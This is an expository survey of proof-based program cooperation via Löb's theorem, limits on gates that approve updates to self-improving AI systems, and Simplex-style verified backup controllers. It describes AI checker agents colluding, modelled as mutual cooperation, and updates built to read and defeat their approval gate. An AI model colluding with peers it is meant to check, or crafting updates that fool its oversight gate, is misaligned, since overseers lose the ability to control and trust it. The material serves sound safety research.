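A parent couldn't trust its successor because, by Löb's theorem, T can't prove in general that whatever it proves is true. The FairBots need only one case of this, namely that if PA proves that both cooperate, then both cooperate. PA can prove that case without assuming its own soundness, because the programs are written to cooperate when such a proof exists. A FairBot acts when it finds a proof that the other will cooperate, whereas in the procrastination paradox a proof that a later agent would act was a reason to wait.

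When two programs like FairBot play each other, Löb's theorem implies that both take the action they would take on finding a proof, not their fallback. Consider a program that defects if it proves that its opponent will defect, and otherwise cooperates. Two of these programs defect against each other, even though their fallback, unlike FairBot's, is to cooperate. The proof is the same four lines with "defects" in place of "cooperates".

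FairBots don't need to be copies of each other. They can be written in different programming languages, and Barasz and colleagues show that FairBots can even use theories that contradict each other, such as PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent and PA plus the axiom that it isn't. The two theories only need to share a part in which the argument works.

A close relative of FairBot uses the register agent's action condition with the opponent's cooperation as the goal, so it cooperates if it proves "if I cooperate, my opponent will cooperate". *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) calls it CIMCIC and shows that two of them cooperate. Similarly to the earlier argument, if T proves the required implication for each program, both cooperate, which makes both implications true. Therefore, by Löb's theorem, T proves both implications.

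### PrudentBot and the search that fails

FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that cooperates with everyone, and so gets a payoff of 2 when defecting would have given it 3. Barasz and colleagues think this is a mistake. They compare CooperateBot to a cold virus that could have mutated and made you sicker but didn't. Nobody would feel obliged to infect their friends in return.

Their alternative, PrudentBot, cooperates with an opponent only if it finds two proofs:

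- PA proves that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot.
- PA+1 proves that the opponent defects against DefectBot, a program that always defects.

PA+1 is PA with the extra axiom Con(PA). CooperateBot fails the second test because it cooperates even with DefectBot, so PrudentBot defects against it.

PrudentBot needs to look at how its opponent treats a third program. Suppose an agent considers only what PA proves about how its opponent behaves towards it, and PA proves that the agent cooperates with FairBot. PA then proves that FairBot and CooperateBot both cooperate with the agent, so the agent cannot distinguish them and must treat them alike.

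PrudentBot needs the stronger theory to confirm that FairBot defects against DefectBot. FairBot does this only because it finds no proof that DefectBot will cooperate. PA easily proves that DefectBot defects, but it can't prove that FairBot's search for the opposite fails. As with the Gödel machine's search, that would amount to PA proving its own consistency. So, although the search really does fail,

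PA ⊬ ¬□(DefectBot cooperates).

The limit applies to every proof-based agent. If an agent acts exactly when T proves some statement, a consistent T may prove that the agent will act but can never prove that it will stay at its fallback.

If PrudentBot used PA for both tests, it could never prove that a FairBot or another PrudentBot defects against DefectBot, so it would defect against both. PA+1 can prove this because its extra axiom rules out a PA proof that DefectBot cooperates. The first test then passes by Löb's theorem, as it did for two FairBots, so PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot and with itself.

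Proving that a search in PA+1 fails takes a stronger theory. For example, PrudentBot defects against CooperateBot because PA+1 contains no proof that CooperateBot defects against DefectBot, and Barasz and colleagues use PA+2 to prove that PrudentBot defects against CooperateBot. Giving PrudentBot a stronger theory for its second test lets it cooperate with more programs without being exploited. However, no program of this general kind that defects against DefectBot can cooperate with all the others. Barasz and colleagues describe a series of FairBots that rely on increasingly strong consistency assumptions, and any such program fails to cooperate with the FairBots far enough along the series.

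### When the search has a limit

These FairBots are formulas of arithmetic, and whether they cooperate depends on proofs of any length. A real program has to stop searching at some point. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) studies a FairBot that considers only proofs of at most k characters. Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what two such programs would do if k were very large. All of them either wrongly expected the programs to defect or gave an invalid argument for cooperation.

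The programs do cooperate, by a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length. Write □ₙφ for "φ has a proof of at most n characters", and let p(k) be a statement about the number k. The theorem is that

if T ⊢ for all k, (□_f(k) p(k) → p(k)), then for some number K, T ⊢ for all k > K, p(k).

Here f(k) is the length of proof allowed for each k, and it must not grow too slowly. Writing the number k takes about log k characters, and checking T's proofs within T takes more. Critch expects that in a well-designed proof system, the characters needed to check a proof are roughly proportional to its length. Any f that grows faster than log k would then be enough. For the FairBots, f(k) is k, and p(k) is "two FairBots with limit k cooperate". If p(k) has a proof of at most k characters, both programs find it and cooperate, so the theorem applies.

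If k is too small, FairBot defects. With a tiny limit it defects even against CooperateBot, because the proof that CooperateBot cooperates exceeds the limit. When two FairBots play each other, both defect if either one's limit is too low. The program with the low limit defects, so in a sound theory the other can't prove that it cooperates, and defects too. Each gets 1 instead of 2. The theorem establishes that some limit is high enough but doesn't give its value. Someone who sees a FairBot defect may therefore be unable to tell whether its opponent would have defected anyway or its own search was too short.

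The two limits don't have to be equal. Critch proves that a wide range of programs cooperate with each other once both limits are large enough, provided that each program cooperates whenever it finds a proof that the other will. Each program also needs some extra search length to allow for the size of the other's code.

A program that searched for a proof as a FairBot does, but defected after finding it, would have different code from a FairBot. Its opponent would have read that code and might have chosen differently. Critch points out that no program can defect against a FairBot that cooperates, if the theory is sound.

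### Proofs checked by computer

*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026), published in November 2026, gives computer-checked proofs about programs with limited proof searches. The proofs are written in Lean, a language whose small core program checks every step. They run to about 159,000 lines and took about two months. The researchers designed the definitions and theorems, and AI agents built on Anthropic's Claude models wrote most of the code. About 96,000 of the lines are used to prove that the theory can check its own short proofs with reasonable resources. Earlier work had assumed a stronger version of this result, but the weaker version is enough to prove that two FairBots cooperate when their search limits are large enough.

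Duclaux and colleagues also found a spurious proof in the Prisoner's Dilemma. A program called DIMCID defects if it proves "if I cooperate, my opponent will defect". Given a large enough limit, it defects against every program, although Critch, Michael Dennis and Stuart Russell wrote in a 2022 paper that it cooperates with CooperateBot. If DIMCID finds a proof of the implication, it defects, which makes the implication true because its "if" part is false. By Löb's theorem, the proof exists whatever the opponent does. DIMCID thus rejects cooperation for the same empty reason that the other agent rejects the $10. CIMCIC avoids this because, when it finds a proof, it takes the action in the "if" part.

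They settled another open question, about how FairBot plays against CupodBot, their name for the program that defects only on proof. FairBot searches for a proof that CupodBot cooperates, and CupodBot searches for a proof that FairBot defects. Their theory treats the two actions symmetrically, so swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout a proof gives another valid proof of the same length. The swap turns the statement either program is trying to prove into the other's, so both searches succeed or both fail. If both succeeded, CupodBot would defect even though FairBot had proved that it cooperates, which soundness rules out. Both searches therefore fail, whatever the limit on proof length, and the programs use their fallbacks. FairBot defects and gets 3, and CupodBot cooperates and gets 0.

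Failed searches are still a problem when proofs have limited length. A theory can trace a search with limit k to prove that it fails, but that proof may be far longer than k. Duclaux and colleagues show that it must sometimes be longer than k, using a program that follows the rule against predicting itself. The program searches for a proof, of at most k characters, that it will defect against a copy of itself. If it finds one, it cooperates, and otherwise it defects. If the theory is sound, the program can't find such a proof, because it would then cooperate and the proof would be wrong. So it defects. Any proof that the search fails and the program therefore defects must be longer than k characters, since otherwise the search would have found it.

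This leaves PrudentBot's behaviour uncertain when both its searches have the same limit as its opponent's. To cooperate with a FairBot or another PrudentBot, it must prove within that limit that the opponent's search fails against DefectBot. Whether such a proof fits depends on how many characters a theory needs to prove that it has no proof of a contradiction in n characters or fewer. Logicians know that this number grows at least as fast as some small power of n, but they don't know whether about n characters are enough. If they aren't, PrudentBot defects against FairBot and against itself. Duclaux and colleagues settled 69 of the 78 pairings in their main set of twelve programs and showed that the other nine depend on questions of this kind.

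They also studied programs that have only part of the information needed for a proof about their actual opponent. Each program receives a signal giving probabilities for which program it faces, and cooperates if the probability of facing one it would cooperate with is at least α. They simulated populations in which the more successful of eight programs spread, assuming that short proofs of failed searches don't exist. In one set of simulations, full cooperation became possible once the signals removed 14% of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity at α = 0.5, and 48% at α = 0.8. At α = 1, where a program cooperates only if it is certain, full cooperation required signals that identified the opponent exactly.

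Duclaux and colleagues use cooperation here to model collusion between AI agents that are supposed to check one another. The overseer of such agents wants mutual defection, so a program that defects because it lacks the certainty it requires is doing what the overseer wants.

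## A gate that approves updates to a self-improving system

An update to an AI system can read the code of the gate that must approve it, just as the programs in the Prisoner's Dilemma read each other's code before they choose. Suppose the update runs the gate on itself, then behaves badly if the gate approves and well if the gate rejects, so that either decision is wrong. *The Self-Improvement Problem*, by Brian Moser and colleagues, uses this trick to prove a theorem about every automatic gate, including test suites, AI reviewers and reward models (models trained to score another model's output). When such a gate rejects an update, the system keeps its present version.

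### Why no gate is both sound and complete

Let p be the current program and q the proposed replacement. Moser and colleagues score programs with a function J, where J(p) is 1 if p outputs 1 on input 0, and 0 if p outputs anything else or runs forever. The update is an improvement if J(q) > J(p). The gate V takes both programs and always finishes, returning V(p, q) = 1 to approve the update or 0 to reject it. It is sound if it approves only improvements, and complete if it approves every improvement.

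Suppose p outputs 0, so J(p) = 0. Let q be a program that computes V(p, q) and then outputs 1 − V(p, q). To do this, q needs a copy of its own code, and Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees that such a program exists.

1. If V(p, q) = 1, then q outputs 0 and J(q) = 0. The gate has approved an update that is no improvement, so it is not sound.
2. If V(p, q) = 0, then q outputs 1 and J(q) = 1. The gate has rejected an improvement, so it is not complete.

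The gate always finishes, so q always gives an output, and one of the two cases must hold. The argument works for any score that depends only on what a program computes and ranks at least one program above another. Moser and colleagues acknowledge that this is close to Rice's theorem, but their proof also constructs the update that defeats the gate.

Letting the gate choose from a list doesn't help. Suppose a search program reads the code of a generator of proposals and must return an improvement whenever the generator offers one. Moser and colleagues construct a generator whose first proposal is q and whose other proposals are all copies of p. This time q runs the search program, and outputs 0 if the search returns q and 1 if it doesn't. If the search returns q, then q outputs 0 and is not an improvement. If the search returns anything else, then q outputs 1 and is the only improvement on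 the list, so the search has failed to return it.

A gate that makes random choices fails too, even if it is allowed to err on each update with probability up to 1/3. If the gate halts on every sequence of coin tosses, a deterministic program can go through all the sequences, calculate the exact probability of approval, and approve when it is at least 1/2. That program would be a sound and complete gate, which the theorem rules out. Keeping the gate's code secret makes q harder to write, but q still exists, and a proposer may learn to predict the gate from its past decisions. *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* (2025) extends a related result from halting to harmful behaviour, for programs that call the AI system meant to check them.

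The theorem doesn't cover a gate that consults a person, because the person isn't part of the program. Human judgement could therefore do better, but the theorem gives no reason to expect that it will. The results for gates and for search come with Lean proofs.

### What a sound gate can still approve

A sound gate must reject its own q, and q is then a real improvement. Anyone can confirm this by running q until it outputs 1. A designer could add a second sound gate that runs programs for longer and approves this q, but the two gates together form a new gate with its own q.

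A Gödel machine whose theory is sound has a sound gate. Moser and colleagues show that any such proof-based gate misses infinitely many improvements. Suppose a particular program outputs 1. It improves on every program that never outputs 1. A computer can list every update the gate would approve by trying all proofs in turn. If the gate missed only finitely many improvements, adding them to the list would give a complete list of the programs that never output 1. One could then decide whether any given program outputs 1 by running it while reading through the list, which Turing's theorem rules out. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) extends such limits to a program's observable behaviour, including operations that are not part of its output.

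The gate can also approve infinitely many improvements. Whenever the old program finishes with 0 and the new one with 1, a record of the two runs proves the improvement. The theorem doesn't determine what share of useful updates a sound gate must reject. It might be nearly all of them, or it might be tiny if proposals rarely depend on the gate's decision and their effects are easy to prove.

### Time limits and drift

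Designers can recover both properties by changing what the gate measures. Suppose the gate gives each program at most T steps to answer and considers a fixed number of proposals, which must also arrive within a time limit. It can then run them all and pick the first that scores higher than the present program. By this bounded score, the gate never approves a bad proposal and never misses a good one. The earlier trick fails because q would have to run the gate, which may itself spend T steps on each program, so q cannot answer in time and scores 0. Moser and colleagues' Lean proofs cover this result too.

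But the bounded score can rise while the system gets worse. Suppose there are ten tasks, and the first program solves them all but always takes longer than T steps. Its true score is 10 and its bounded score is 0. The first update makes the program solve one task within T steps, leaves eight as they were, and makes it fail the tenth. The bounded score rises to 1, so the gate approves the update, but the true score falls to 9. After five such updates, the program solves five tasks within T steps and fails the other five, so both scores are 5.

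A test with a time limit can't distinguish a slow right answer from a wrong one, so the loss in this example goes undetected even without any attempt to deceive the gate. Moser and colleagues suggest occasionally repeating the evaluation with a longer limit, which would expose the loss. They leave open how fast the true score could fall if the proposer adapts to the schedule of longer tests. The Darwin Gödel Machine and its successors, which select updates by benchmark results, have the same weakness.

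### Total risk and total benefit

Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, asks how many updates a gate can approve over a long run if it must make few mistakes. Let δₙ be the probability that the gate approves the nth update if that update is unsafe. Let TPRₙ, the true positive rate, be the probability that it approves the update if it is safe. Scrivens wants

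Σ δₙ < ∞ and Σ TPRₙ = ∞.

The first condition bounds the total risk. The second requires the gate to keep approving safe updates without limit, so a gate that rejects every update meets only the first condition.

Many gates are classifiers, which look at some features of an update and predict whether it is safe. For these, Scrivens uses a standard inequality,

TPRₙ ≤ C δₙ^β, with 0 < β < 1,

where C and β depend on how differently safe and unsafe updates are distributed. Let P⁺ and P⁻ be the distributions of the features for safe and unsafe updates, and let A be the set of features the gate approves. Then TPRₙ is the integral over A of the ratio dP⁺/dP⁻, weighted by P⁻. Hölder's inequality, a general bound on the integral of a product, splits this into a constant that measures how large the ratio gets and a power of P⁻(A), which is δₙ.

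If the risk falls like 1/n², its sum is finite. When β is 2/3, the true positive rate is then at most a constant times 1/n^(4/3), which also has a finite sum, so the gate eventually stops approving updates. The same happens for any risk that falls like 1/nᵖ with p > 1, provided that the ratio is not extremely large too often. Scrivens notes an exception for risks that shrink more slowly but still have a finite sum, such as 1/(n ln² n), where the best classifier may meet both conditions.

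Over a finite run, a classifier can reject almost all safe updates. Suppose it sees one normally distributed feature, whose average is one standard deviation higher for safe updates than for unsafe ones. If its total risk budget is 1 over a million updates, split evenly, it can have at most a one-in-a-million chance of approving each unsafe update. Its cutoff must then be 4.75 standard deviations above the unsafe average, which is 3.75 above the safe average. A safe update passes with a probability of about 0.000087, so the gate would approve only about 87 updates even if all million were safe. A verifier that never approves an unsafe update and passes half of the safe ones would approve 500,000. Both figures count safe updates, whether or not they improve the system.

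### Do safe and unsafe updates overlap?

The inequality assumes that wherever the gate may find a safe update, it may also find an unsafe one. A classifier with no risk of approving an unsafe update must then reject everything. Scrivens calls the assumption structurally unavoidable and supports it with measurements on three simulated robots, where the averages for safe and unsafe updates were 0.059 to 0.091 standard deviations apart. At that distance, the formula behind the figure of 87 allows fewer than two approvals in a million.

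In *Empirical Validation of the Classification–Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates*, Scrivens (2026) also tested 18 classifiers on updates to a 240-parameter neural network that steers a simulated robot around obstacles. None met both conditions. One, a fixed neural network, approved 37% of unsafe updates and 42% of safe ones. Another, which Scrivens retrained every 50 steps, approved nothing after step 42.

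The verifier in these papers works differently. It starts from parameters θ₀ that somebody has shown to be safe by a margin m, such as the robot's smallest distance from any obstacle. It also needs a Lipschitz constant L, a limit on how far the robot's path can shift for each unit of change in the parameters. The gate approves new parameters θ only if

‖θ − θ₀‖ < m/L.

The path then shifts by less than m, so the robot still avoids every obstacle in the tested scenarios. Checking the distance takes almost no computation.

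This verifier also shows how the overlap assumption can fail. Its only feature is the distance from θ₀, and at distances below m/L there are safe updates but no unsafe ones. A classifier that used the same feature and cutoff would make the same decisions, so Scrivens's division between classification and verification is less fundamental than it looks. The more important questions are whether the gate measures something that rules out unsafe updates in some region, and whether anyone can prove that it does. Scrivens concedes that the theorem doesn't apply if designers restrict updates beforehand to a region they have verified.

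The robot experiment was also an easy test for the verifier. It correctly approved all 500 updates, but a gate that approved everything would have done the same. The updates were about 30 times smaller than those the classifiers had to judge. At that larger size, a typical update would have been about 20 times longer than the permitted radius, and the verifier would have rejected almost all of them.

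A verifier that stays near one θ₀ can approve infinitely many updates with little improvement, because they all lie in the same small region. In the 240-parameter network, the best use of this region improved performance by about 3%. To go further, the system must move to the edge, confirm with the resource-intensive safety test that it still has a margin, and start a new region there. On a simulated robot arm, ten such moves gave a larger gain with no unsafe approvals. This process guarantees safety but not better performance, because the next region may contain no useful update.

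Scrivens tried the method on GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, while training an add-on of 147,456 parameters. All 50 changes sampled inside the permitted region were safe, and the estimated true positive rate was 0.352. The result depends on several conditions:

- "Safe" meant that the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, stayed below twice its starting value. A model can pass this test and still give harmful answers.
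- Scrivens estimated the Lipschitz constant from 100 random directions and multiplied it by five for caution, but did not prove that it was large enough.
- Fifty successes are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 6%.
- Of 100 changes sampled outside the region, 92 were safe as well.

Scrivens could prove the constant for smaller networks, but the permitted radius shrank from 0.009 for a network with 84 parameters to 0.00003 for one with 17,408. For a model the size of GPT-2, a bound derived by formula allows between three and four training steps. In a companion experiment, again using estimated constants, Qwen2.5-7B, which has 7.6 billion parameters, moved through 42 regions in 200 steps without a detected violation. A stricter safety test with 50 prompts then caught 20 violations that the simpler test had missed.

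### A budget of permitted error

A designer who can't get proofs may still limit the chance of ever approving a bad update. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, replace the Gödel machine's proof with a statistical test. The system freezes a candidate, reserves a permitted error probability αₖ for the kth test, and only then compares the candidate with the present version on fresh data. The permitted errors must add up to no more than a fixed budget, such as 5%. One choice is

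αₖ = 0.05 / (k(k + 1)),

which allows an error of 2.5% on the first test and about 0.045% on the tenth. The probability of at least one mistake is at most the sum of the separate probabilities, so the chance of ever approving an update that brings no improvement stays below 5%.

The guarantee applies to one fixed score. It holds only if each test is valid and the system cannot rewrite its own gate, as a Gödel machine can. The system might never approve an update, and each failed test uses up part of the budget.

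Wu and colleagues measured how many improvements their gate missed, comparing it with a simpler gate that allowed a 5% error on every test. Each simulated run had 40 proposals, of which about 18 were real improvements. When the larger improvements raised the score by 0.25, the stricter gate approved an average of 5.029 improvements per run and the simpler gate approved 5.358. When the larger improvements raised the score by only 0.10, the averages fell to 0.321 and 1.303, so the stricter gate missed more than 98% of the real improvements.

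Part of the problem is that each test is harder to pass than the last. An improvement of 0.10 had a 28.7% chance of approval at a permitted error of 5%, but only a 4.6% chance at the level for the tenth test. At that level, no test limited to the same 512 observations could have raised the chance above 14.6%. The extra strictness cut the share of runs with a mistaken approval from nearly 4% to at most 0.2%, but it prevented very little harm, because almost all of the mistakes it avoided were approvals of updates that made no difference.

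Testing helped more in another experiment, in which the system chose settings for a numerical calculation. A gate that relied on a quick trial of eight tasks approved at least one harmful update in 76.5% of runs. Wu and colleagues' gate approved no harmful updates in 2,000 runs, and the system ended with a slightly higher success rate (77.7% against 75.8%), but the gate used nearly nine times as many comparisons. Rejecting every update left the success rate at 47.2%. In a short test with an image classifier, their gate approved a candidate that was about 12 percentage points more accurate, then rejected a second whose advantage had disappeared on fresh data.

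Wu and colleagues prove that the total number of approvals is finite if the evidence available to each test stays limited in a certain technical sense. This resembles Scrivens's result. Scrivens's classifier approves so little because it uses only a fixed set of features of each update. A gate can avoid both limits by collecting more evidence as testing continues. By Wu and colleagues' formula, about 2,400 observations are enough to approve an improvement of 0.10 with 90% probability on the first test, and about 10,000 are enough on the millionth. However, the evidence needed grows quickly as improvements get smaller, and a score between 0 and 1 can rise by 0.10 at most ten times.

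An update may also test well yet make later learning harder. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, consider a learner that may keep enlarging the set of patterns it can fit. Each enlargement may look useful on the data at hand, but without a limit the learner may come to fit chance patterns in the data. They propose a gate that requires a minimum gain on separate test data and caps the complexity of the set. The cap preserves the guarantee that the system can learn from limited data, but the gate rejects any update that exceeds it, however good.

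### Can anyone verify a general system?

Gumbau Mezquita draws a much broader conclusion from undecidability. Let Φ be a rule that turns each program x into its next version. Gumbau Mezquita uses Rice's theorem to prove that, under certain conditions on Φ, no algorithm can decide for every x whether the update preserves x's safety status. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that a system can have a lasting certificate of safety only if it has stopped changing what it computes, and that such a system is no longer general.

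Rice's theorem still allows a proof about a single fixed program. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'*, from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, and *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (2026) both make this point. Engineers have proved, for example, that a whole operating system works as specified.

*Limits of Uniform Certification in the Standard Turing Model* (2026) disputes this, arguing that a proof about one program must still cover its behaviour on all inputs, so the limits behind Rice's theorem remain. This confuses whether an algorithm can decide the question with whether anyone knows or can prove the answer. For a single program the question has one correct answer, and an algorithm that prints that answer decides it. The difficulty is that nobody may know the answer or be able to prove it, and that varies from program to program.

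A system that keeps changing can also have a lasting certificate. Melo and colleagues describe a filter that passes each output of a model to a judge, a fixed program that decides whether the output is acceptable. If it isn't, the system returns a dummy output that the judge is known to accept. Suppose the system also returns the dummy output when a time limit runs out, and the model can rewrite itself in any way that leaves the filter unchanged. Then one short proof shows that every output of every later version will pass the judge. The system can keep changing what it computes forever, and it loses only the outputs that are too slow or that the judge rejects.

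Gumbau Mezquita accepts that restricting the permitted changes can avoid the theorem, but thinks this sacrifices generality. That objection seems too strong for a system that can still produce any acceptable output in time. In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (2025), Melo, Máximo and colleagues plan to build systems from proven parts, and also require that the system always stop.

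Gumbau Mezquita replies that no algorithm can certify safety across all possible finite machines, and that a system that rewrites itself might become any of them. But a designer who restricts the updates only has to certify the machines those updates can produce. Gumbau Mezquita also proves that any gate that observes a system's outputs on only finitely many inputs can approve a system that behaves well on those inputs and badly on others. This is a sound warning about testing, but a proof can use the program's code to cover infinitely many inputs. For the same reason, a supervisor that checks proofs can be a small fixed program and doesn't have to be as capable as the system it supervises.

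The objection about computing time is stronger because, as with Hibbard's finite domains, checking every case may take far too long. Even 2⁸⁰, which Melo and colleagues give as an example of a manageable number of steps, would take nearly 40 million years at a billion steps a second. The filter avoids this by checking only the outputs the model produces.

The filter can be no more reliable than its judge, and Melo and colleagues regard writing one as the main practical difficulty. A judge that evaluates single outputs may also miss harm that builds up over many steps, as when an agent calls a language model in a loop. Melo and colleagues would force the whole loop to stop after a fixed number of steps so that its behaviour is at least decidable, but they acknowledge that this does not make it aligned. The proof also holds for a model that never finishes in time, in which case the system returns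 only the dummy output.

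## Controllers that switch to a verified backup

Melo and colleagues' filter can return a dummy output because an empty answer does no harm, but a moving car has no equally harmless output. If its software stops sending commands at 20 m/s, the car keeps moving, and in a bend it leaves the road. Control engineers therefore replace "do nothing" with a second controller that actively keeps the machine safe, and they prove beforehand that it works. What this controller does depends on the machine. A ground vehicle can stop somewhere safe, but a fixed-wing aircraft has to circle, and a spacecraft can move to a safe orbit (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021, *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*).

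### The Simplex architecture

Lui Sha described the best-known design of this kind, the Simplex architecture, in a 2001 paper. Crenshaw (2008) summarises it as a way to combine two algorithms so that a system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other. It has three parts:

- The advanced controller does the job well, but nobody has verified it. It may be a neural network or a human pilot.
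- The backup controller is simple enough to verify.
- The switch passes on the advanced controller's commands unless they could take the machine somewhere the backup can't save it.

According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), the architecture's original purpose was to test new controllers on dangerous equipment and to update control software while it was running. The safety proof covers only the backup and the switch, so engineers can replace the advanced controller without redoing the proof.

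The backup doesn't have to do the same job as the advanced controller. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes the backup as deliberately less capable, so that its behaviour is predictable and engineers can analyse it. What the backup can still do determines what the whole system can guarantee. Suppose a fast, unverified program sorts a list, a checker inspects the result, and a slow, verified program sorts the list again if the result is wrong. The list always gets sorted, so this system has a performance guarantee. A car whose backup is to brake has only a safety guarantee, because braking doesn't get the car to its destination.

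Both guarantees assume that the backup and the switch run. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that they must run in every control cycle, and that a fault in the operating system can crash both.

### States from which the backup works

A car two feet from a wall and moving towards it at 100 miles per hour hasn't hit anything yet, but no controller can prevent the crash. Hobbs and colleagues use this example to show why the switch must check whether the backup could still keep the machine safe from its present state, not just whether that state is acceptable.

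Let A be the set of acceptable states, and let φ(t, x) be the state the machine reaches if it starts at x and the backup runs for time t. A safe set S is a part of A such that

if x ∈ S, then φ(t, x) ∈ S for every t ≥ 0.

Suppose a car is approaching a wall at speed v from a distance d, and its brakes decelerate it at a rate a. The safe states are those where v²/(2a) ≤ d. At 20 m/s and 8 m/s², the car needs 400/16 = 25 m to stop.

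"For every t" makes this a claim about permanent safety, which can be hard to prove, but a finite calculation is often enough. Hobbs and colleagues describe switches that simulate the backup until it reaches a state already known to be permanently safe, such as a standstill in a suitable place. Because the switch acts only at intervals, it must intervene before the machine leaves S. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes a common solution, which is to shrink S by the furthest the state could move in one interval.

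### The braking example

Suppose the car replans every half second. At 20 m/s it covers 10 m before it can change its plan, and then needs 25 m to stop, so it may continue only if it has 35 m clear. The following rule keeps it safe:

1. The car begins with a proven plan that ends in a safe state. If it is parked, the plan is to stay parked.
2. Every half second, the advanced controller proposes a new plan, which is to drive for another half second and then brake. The car adopts this plan only if the switch confirms that the whole of it is safe, including the braking.
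3. Otherwise, the car finishes the old plan, which means that it brakes.

Whichever plan the car follows, it will have a proven plan that ends in a safe state at the next step, and so at every step after that. If the car starts 100 m from a wall, it continues at 100 m, 90 m and so on down to 40 m. At 30 m it has too little room to drive for another half second and then brake, so it brakes immediately and stops 5 m from the wall. If it replanned every tenth of a second, it would need only 27 m of clear road to continue, instead of 35 m.

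The car can delay braking many times without repeating the mistake of the agent that never presses its button. Each delay uses 10 m of road, and the switch allows a delay only after checking that there is enough road for it.

The argument also avoids the Löbian obstacle, even though it covers every future step. An agent that builds a successor has to trust proofs that the successor hasn't found yet. The car, by contrast, stays safe even if every later attempt to find a new plan fails, because its present plan already includes the braking. The designers prove the induction once, outside the controller, for a fixed backup. On the road, the switch only compares numbers such as 30 and 35, and never has to show that everything its own theory proves is true. The obstacle would return if the system could rewrite its backup and switch, and had to justify the new versions in the same theory.

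Like other safety guarantees, the induction also holds for a car that stays parked.

### Fail-safe plans in traffic

A road that is clear now may not stay clear, so the verification software in *Fail-Safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization* (Pek and Althoff, 2021) calculates everywhere that each nearby road user could legally go. An ordinary planner first proposes a route based on what the others will probably do. The verification software then finds the last point on this route from which the car could still avoid every possible collision, and adds an emergency manoeuvre that starts there. The car may follow only the combined plan. If the software can't find a new one in time, the car continues with the previous plan, including its emergency manoeuvre.

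A car behind a moving vehicle doesn't need its full stopping distance, because the vehicle ahead can't stop instantly either. If that vehicle moves at speed w and can brake at rate b, which is at least as hard as the car can brake, the required gap is

v²/2a − w²/2b + vδ,

where δ is the delay before the car brakes. At equal speeds and with equal brakes, the first two terms cancel. With a delay of half a second at 20 m/s, the gap is 10 m.

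The car can also swerve. With Pek and Althoff's figures, moving sideways one 3.5 m lane at 8 m/s² takes about 0.94 seconds, not counting the steering delay. At 20 m/s the car travels about 19 m in that time. If the next lane is free for long enough to stop in, the car in the braking example needs only 29 m clear in its own lane.

Pek and Althoff ran 127 driving experiments with a BMW without a collision. In one, they gave the car a malicious planner that chose random speeds and weaved, and put a foam dummy vehicle in its lane. The car stopped directly in front of the dummy.

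They also measured how often the software would intervene in ordinary driving. People drove a 17 km route near Munich in afternoon traffic, and the software checked the recordings afterwards. In the drive with the most interventions, it failed to verify 101 of 6,157 situations, or 1.64%. Of these, 47 were really unsafe, most often because the driver was too close to the vehicle ahead. The other 54 were false alarms:

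- In 33 cases, the software didn't know the right-of-way rules and expected other vehicles to turn in front of the car.
- In 14 cases, its solver failed to find an emergency manoeuvre although one existed.
- In 7 cases, a vehicle had driven off the edge of the map into a parking area, and the software assumed that it could go anywhere.

The longest needless intervention would have lasted 1.75 seconds and slowed the car by about 30%. This is a small disruption, but the drivers had the right of way on most of the route. The software also never controlled the car, and a recording can't show how an intervention would have changed the traffic that followed.

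The proof covers only what other road users may legally do. If somebody breaks the rules, Pek and Althoff don't guarantee that the car will avoid a crash, though they can show who was at fault if one happens.

### Oversized safety margins

Engineers can seldom calculate the largest safe set, so they use a smaller one they can prove safe. This preserves the guarantee but makes the switch intervene earlier than necessary. Suppose the designers of the car allow for a wet road, on which it brakes at only 4 m/s². Its stopping distance from 20 m/s is then 50 m, and it needs 60 m clear even when the road is dry. With 35 m clear, it could drive at only about 15 m/s.

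Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues reduce this loss in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026). They divide the possible conditions into ranges and calculate a safe set for each in advance. While the machine is running, the switch uses the sets that fit the present conditions. They also give the switch several backups, which enlarges the safe set because only one of them has to work. Their robot stayed safe when they introduced faults and when a controller trained to imitate examples was steering. The switch took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 at worst, less than 10% of the time between commands.

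Letting the two controllers share information can also reduce unnecessary interventions. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) describes an earlier system, Neural Simplex, in which the backup passes some information to the advanced controller. The paper extends this cooperation to the software that interprets the sensors.

People may also turn off a backup that takes over when it isn't needed. The F-16 fighter has a backup called Auto GCAS, which rolls the wings level and pulls up when the aircraft is about to hit the ground. In May 2016 it saved a student pilot who had lost consciousness and whose aircraft had dropped from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 feet in less than ten seconds. Yet its designers ranked preventing collisions third, after doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot. Hobbs and colleagues report that one pilot thought a single false alarm would probably make pilots switch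 the system off.

In 1995, researchers had pilots dive towards the ground and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable, to find out when an intervention would feel justified. The designers concluded that Auto GCAS should wait until less than 1.5 seconds remained before it would be too late to avoid a crash. It must also stay inactive if a system it depends on has failed. Doing nothing is acceptable as a last resort because a pilot is normally flying the aircraft.

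### Switching back

After the backup takes over, a rule has to determine when the advanced controller may resume. *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture for Systems with Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics* (2022) notes that this rule doesn't affect safety, since the switch can always intervene again, so designers can use a rule of thumb. The paper's rule returns control when the machine seems likely to stay clear of danger for at least m steps, judging by its current safety margin and how fast that margin is changing. A rule that guaranteed m steps without another intervention might leave the backup in control for longer than desired.

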